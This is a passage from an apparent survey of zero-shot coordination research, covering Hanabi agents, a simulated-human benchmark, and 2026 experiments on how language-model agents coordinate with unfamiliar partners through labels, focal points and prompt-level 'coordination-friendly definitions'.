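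| SAD + auxiliary task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Off-belief learning scores highest when its agents are paired across seeds and lowest when they are paired with agents trained by other algorithms. Its runs all reach the same policy, but their training doesn't prepare them for partners with a different one. Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between the two scores is a modest 0.24. Self-play scores predict success with other algorithms even less well, with a correlation of −0.23, and Lucas and Allen call them a poor indicator of coordination with strangers.

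The correlation of 0.24 for scores between seeds is low because of one method, off-belief learning. Among the other eight algorithms, the correlation is about 0.95. But most of the agents in the pool are variants of SAD or of the method underlying it, so these eight were mostly paired with similar agents. Cross-play between seeds thus predicted success with similar agents quite well, but it failed for the one method that had learned to play very differently. There are exceptions even among similar methods. For example, adding other-play to SAD with the auxiliary task raised the score between seeds by more than four points but did not raise the score with other algorithms.

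Lucas and Allen note that such scores depend on the agents in the pool, which could favour some methods. The standard errors, all 0.02 or less, reflect the very large number of games, not the number of training runs, which was only five for off-belief learning.

Any-Play also depends on the developer choosing the right number of possible values for its random number. In the cat-and-dog game, all ten runs learned to remove the barrier when there were four values, the same as the number of Alice's actions. Alice then used her action to reveal the number, which left her no way to signal the pet. With two, three, five or six values, some runs still learned incompatible codes.

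### Human-like partners in Hanabi

The choice of partners can also reverse conclusions about off-belief learning. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a standard test with simulated human players. They first trained agents to imitate moves from 101,096 two-player games on the website hanab.live, where players follow shared conventions. Agents trained only by imitation make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and these agents lost all their lives in 11 to 18 percent of games with copies of themselves. The team therefore trained them further with reinforcement learning, penalizing departures from the imitated style.

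The finished agents lost at most 0.1 percent of such games. They predicted a human player's exact move 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 to 71 percent for agents trained only to imitate people, and gave hints about as often as people do. To keep anyone from training on these agents, Dizdarević and colleagues run them on their own server and limit each registered entrant to 1,000 games. Entrants may train on a small set of published games, including 1,858 two-player games. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

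| Method | Uses human games | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| IPPO | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation only | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning did best without having seen any human games, and came within two points of the 22.76 that the simulated humans score with each other. It had averaged 1.0 with ordinary self-play agents. This difference is probably because human conventions build on the literal content of hints, which off-belief learning also uses, while self-play agents assign hints arbitrary meanings.

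Here the score between seeds did predict the order: off-belief learning first, then other-play, then ordinary self-play. The evidence is limited because some entries, including IPPO and Fictitious Co-Play, come from a single training run. The large difference between other-play's mean and median suggests that it played well in most games but lost all its lives in many others. Its mean isn't comparable with the 15.75 it averaged with people in 2020, because teams then kept their points after losing.

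The simulated players represent one online community with its own conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that only games with real people can fully validate them. They also report no results for agents trained with a strong entropy bonus, the method with the highest score between seeds, so their results do not show how well that method would do with human-like partners.

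## Language-model agents and meaningful labels, 2026

The agents described so far learned from rewards, and the names of their actions meant nothing to them. A language model receives a description of the game in words and can use those words to predict what a partner will do. If ten levers give the same reward and one of them is called "home", two language models might both pull it, much as Schelling's students chose Grand Central. The label-free coordination problem rules this out because its referee shuffles the names.

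Meaningful names can therefore help strangers score higher than the label-free optimum. They can also make strangers fail at games that would be easy without names, because the same words may suggest several conventions. Hayler and colleagues found both effects in a set of small games.

### Text agents and code agents

Before choosing each action, a text agent reads the rules, its role and what it has seen so far. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program that contains a complete policy for each player.

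Neither kind of agent trains on the game, so there is no training seed to vary. Hayler and colleagues treat each independent answer from the model as the counterpart of a training run. Two programs that the same model writes in separate answers correspond to agents from different seeds, while programs by different models are more like agents from different developers.

The comparison is less exact for text agents. Two copies of one model in different roles count as self-play, but they have never been trained together and may well fail to coordinate.

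In their prompts, Hayler and colleagues explained that agents would meet independently generated partners and should aim for a high score with them. They also used the models' least random setting, so two programs by the same model may agree mainly because the model repeats itself, although most leading models still vary somewhat at that setting. The model also starts from the same words in the same order each time, just as agents from different seeds usually share one numbering of the levers.

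### Two opposite signals, both "natural"

Hayler and colleagues' main example is the cat-and-dog game, with the payoffs of the 2021 original. A wall hides the animal from Bob, but Alice can use a light to signal which animal it is. They earn 10 if they share a light code and lose 10 if their codes are opposite, so strangers should remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean cat, which worked when it was paired with a copy of itself. In one failed game, it wrote as Alice that nothing favoured either code, but then that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "light on" meaning dog as the natural convention because a light suggests a warning.

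To see how each model acts in a given situation, Hayler and colleagues prompted it 100 times from that point in the game. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light when playing Alice, regardless of which animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from this signal, so if he guesses, the team averages 0, and Alice would have done better to quit for a reward of 1. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the recommended strategy, removing the wall as Alice and quitting as Bob if they saw only the light.

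Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy worsened the results. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases, but it did so in only about 5 percent once told, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95 percent of the time, but this fell to about half the time when they saw a dog. The models also guessed more often when playing Bob. A model with a stable preference for one code could have earned 10 with its copy, but these models acted as if they had such a preference when they did not.

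Rewording the game also changed the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. When a red and a blue light replaced "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B quit more often as Alice when the game was translated into German.

Conventions based on alphabetical order can also fail under translation. "Cat" comes before "dog", but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so two agents that follow the same alphabetical rule in different languages can end up with opposite codes. The German experiment did not measure this failure, because it recorded only how each model's own choices changed.

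### How alphabetical order helps and hurts

In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before making their own. The reward depends on both cards and both choices. If both players choose B, they always earn 8, but they can earn 10 if the first player's choice reveals which card they hold.

Only one code earns 10 every time in the original game: A for card 2 and C for card 1. Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the opposite code works equally well. This tie should make the game harder for strangers, and earlier methods for zero-shot coordination settle for the safe 8. Code agents did better in the modified game:

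| Game | Safe score | Program with itself | Same model, separate generations | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, modified | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |

In the modified game, nearly all the programs could use A for card 1 and C for card 2, because both lists are in their usual order. In the original game, the code that follows the usual order is not the one with the best payoff. GPT-5.2 worked out the best code from the payoffs, while Claude Opus 4.5 called A for card 1 and B for card 2 "natural", although it calculated that this code averages only 9.

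Text agents did not benefit in the same way. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.88 in the modified game, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.80, both slightly below the safe score. They earned nothing in about a fifth of their games.

Agents that all look for an order may still find different ones. In the cat-and-dog game, some code agents put "on" before "off" and matched the cat with "on", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched the cat with "off".

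In Ad-Hoc Conventions, a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, the levers are called blue and red, and the signals are square and circle. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the prompt and paired square with blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically and paired circle with blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the lever in the first round, then used square for "same as last time" and circle for "changed". These codes are incompatible, and programs by different models averaged about half of what they could have earned by revealing the lever every time.

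The cat-and-dog scores also show why pairing separate generations of one model is a weak test. GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with each other but −3.03 with other models' programs. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 10 with each other and −1.63 with other models' programs. Judged only by the same-model scores, each model would seem to have solved the problem. Those scores come from only three pairs of programs per model, but the failures between models are too large to dismiss.

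### A red arrow against a better payoff

Hayler and colleagues designed two further games in which the labels favor one option and the payoffs favor another. In the first, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, while a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Agents could coordinate on either lever, but if half of them prefer each, two agents that have never played together will choose different levers half the time.

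In the second game, Alice knows which of four numbered columns is active and tells Bob by choosing a row from A to D. Pairing A with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4 earns 1 every time. The less obvious pairing of A with 3, B with 1, C with 4 and D with 2 earns 1.01. The two codes disagree on every row, so if Alice uses one and Bob uses the other, they always earn nothing. Agents that ignored names would have no difficulty, because only one code earns the highest payoff.

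Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher payoff. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs of the first game and the alphabetical code in three of six runs of the second. Pairs of different models scored low. The agents understood both options but had no shared rule for choosing between them.

Names work better when their meaning relates directly to the task. In the Hint-Guess game, each card has a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. People usually show a card identical to the target if they have one, or a similar one otherwise. They may also show a card that resembles none of the guesser's other cards, so that the guesser finds the target by elimination.

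Four models played this game as text agents. They gave the hints people would give in every simple case and in 94 percent of the cases that combined similarity with elimination, though each model played only 12 games of each type. The models' scores matched those of human players.

The occasional failures were unlike human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the hinter, once showed card 1C because the target was 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast held that card but ignored the match. It sorted both hands and chose 2A because 2A had the same position in its own hand as 1C had in the hinter's. Code agents wrote many rules of this kind and coordinated poorly.

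### Do separate models find the same focal point?

Other experiments tested whether models converge on the same word. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter or a city. When matching was rewarded, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for two people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

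Telling the models that their partner was a copy had little average effect in this experiment, but it drastically changed GPT-5.2's play in the cat-and-dog game. The tasks may explain the difference. Two copies naming a city only have to give the same answer, and they have no safe option to give up. In the cat-and-dog game, believing that she and Bob share a convention gives Alice a reason to give up a guaranteed 5, and Bob, who has a different role, has to interpret her signal. An average over many models can also hide a large change in one.

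*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games, telling them that they were playing against copies of themselves. Most did well when copies had to choose the same action, but several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible when copies had to choose different actions. Two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in those games. They may have used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" to tell the copies apart, since identical players with no such cue can only randomise.

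Models agree less when they come from different companies. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a test in which five reasoning models answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. They did well on "A capital in Europe", where the obvious answer is Paris, but worse on open-ended prompts. The best model, GPT-5, matched an average of 1.84 of the four others, or 46 percent.

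What stands out to a model may also not stand out to a person. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or beat the human scores, but did worse on some questions. When the possible prizes were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, two people agreed about 87 percent of the time, mostly on money. Two answers drawn from the models agreed about 54 percent of the time, most often on chocolate. From a list of years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number.

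The models also tended to choose the first option on the list. This helps only if both agents see the options in the same order, and Aharon and colleagues shuffled them. Agreement rose when they told each model that it and its partner came from Nottingham. On a question about days and times, two answers then matched about 95 percent of the time, nearly always on Saturday night. The added context gave the models a shared culture, which developers of independent agents cannot always count on.

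*LLM-Coordination* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion than Hayler and colleagues. It reported that language-model agents, unlike agents trained by reinforcement learning, cope well with unfamiliar partners. But like them, it found language-model agents weaker when success depends on a partner's beliefs and intentions, which the cat-and-dog game tests. The two results are compatible if most of the games in which these agents did well required little reasoning about the partner.

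### Stronger models and longer reasoning

More capable models were not consistently better at playing with strangers. In the cat-and-dog game, Qwen3-14B did much better than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is roughly 70 times its size. Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models with different amounts of reasoning before each answer and recorded how often Alice removed the wall:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
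|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5, but even at high effort GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. By contrast, Google's Gemini 3 Pro relied on its light code, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 with every partner when it played Alice in a later test, which suggests that it always removed the wall.

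For GPT-5 mini, the average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues report that longer reasoning made small models like this one more likely to reason as if a shared convention existed. They describe the same decline in Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 are too uncertain to show a trend. Removing reasoning altogether made Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think play markedly worse.

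Aharon and colleagues likewise found no benefit from more reasoning when they tested OpenAI's open models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. The larger model often wrote long justifications and then picked the first option in a shuffled list. Longer reasoning can help an agent recognise that no convention exists, but it can also produce a convincing argument for an arbitrary one.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

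Hayler and colleagues' remedy is for independent developers to agree on a short set of general principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in their agents' prompts. The hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action or policy that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by asking whether an equivalent convention could replace the one it is using, and whether two interchangeable players could swap the roles it has assigned them.

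With this definition, every cat-and-dog game between copies of GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast scored exactly 5. The table shows results for these two models as text agents in four of the nine games. A game counts as a failure if its score is at or below a fixed threshold.

| Game | Model | Score without definition | Score with definition | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
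| | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.38 | 8.22 | 23% | 5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 8.92 | 7.64 | 10% | 18% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
| | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

The definition reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but these counts overstate its benefit. For both models, two of the improved games are Ad-Hoc Conventions and a harder variant of it, in which agents can learn each other's signals over ten rounds. With the definition, the agents revealed the lever nearly every time instead of learning each other's signals. Their scores fell by a third to a half, but the games still counted as improved because the failure threshold is 49.5, just below the score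 for always revealing the lever.

Agents were overcautious in Brittle Bridge too. In this game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses, with a penalty of 1,000, if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. The definition stopped Grok's agents from destroying the bridge, but they often stood waiting for each other to go first. One of them has to go first, and any choice of which one is arbitrary.

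Code agents benefited less. In the cat-and-dog game, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and agents in the red-arrow game now consistently chose the higher payoff. In the modified Tiny Hanabi, where the alphabetical code had worked almost perfectly, the definition lowered the score from 9.53 to 7.10. The programs by Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all switched to the safe option, while most of those by Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 kept a code. The average was therefore below the 8 they would have earned if all had played safe.

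Hayler and colleagues also compared the definition with worked examples from three other games. Averaged over the twelve pairings of different models, the cat-and-dog score was 2.9 without help, 4.8 with the examples and 5.0 with the definition. The difference between the two aids is small, and each pairing played only five games, but agents with the definition earned 5 in every game. With the examples, some pairings still lost games, including DeepSeek V3.2 paired with a copy of itself, which averaged −1.

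### Letting a model write the definition

Since the hand-written version was only a first attempt, Hayler and colleagues automated the search for a better one. The procedure starts from five definitions and repeats these steps 20 times:

1. GPT-5.4 adds, removes or rewrites a principle in one of the best definitions so far.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes several programs for a game without seeing the definition, and a second prompt revises any program that violates it.
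3. The revised programs play each other. If the new definition beats the one it came from in a quick test on one game, it goes on to a full test on the cat-and-dog game and Brittle Bridge.
4. It stays in the pool unless another definition does at least as well in both games and better in one.

The winning definition is about a third as long as the hand-written one. It favours actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and discourages those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Although the search used code agents, this definition raised Grok 4.1 Fast's average score as a text agent more than the hand-written one did. It also modestly improved scores between programs written by different models, but averaged over several models, it didn't improve scores between programs generated separately by the same model. In a small version of Hanabi,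 neither definition helped text agents.

### How this differs from agreeing on an algorithm

A coordination-friendly definition plays the same role as the learning rule in Hu and colleagues' original argument. It also fits Treutlein and colleagues' stricter setting, in which principals share ideas but not code, because anyone can add a few sentences to a prompt.

But each model has to interpret a definition. One model may treat alphabetical order as an arbitrary convention and another may not, as the results in the modified Tiny Hanabi suggest. A definition therefore doesn't fix the probability of every policy that may result, as a learning algorithm does, so nobody can calculate its value the way Treutlein and colleagues calculate an algorithm's.

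Like algorithms, definitions can also allow rules that depend on the labels. Developers could agree on "match lists in alphabetical order", which would earn 10 in an English cat-and-dog game but could fail if one agent read German. The automated search does not exclude such rules, because all its agents read the same words. A search using versions of the game privately renamed or translated for each agent would put these rules at a disadvantage.

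One of the nine games does hide the common labels. Two agents choose among five identical levers for ten rounds, earning 1 point for each match, and each sees the levers numbered in its own random order. Players who use loop avoidance and then repeat their first match would average about 8.7 points, by Kuusisto and Rönnholm's figures. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 without the hand-written definition and 6.88 with it, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08 and 6.28. The differences between having the definition and not having it are small enough to be chance. Under the definition, agents should avoid arbitrary choices, but they still have to work out how to use their first misses to find a common lever.
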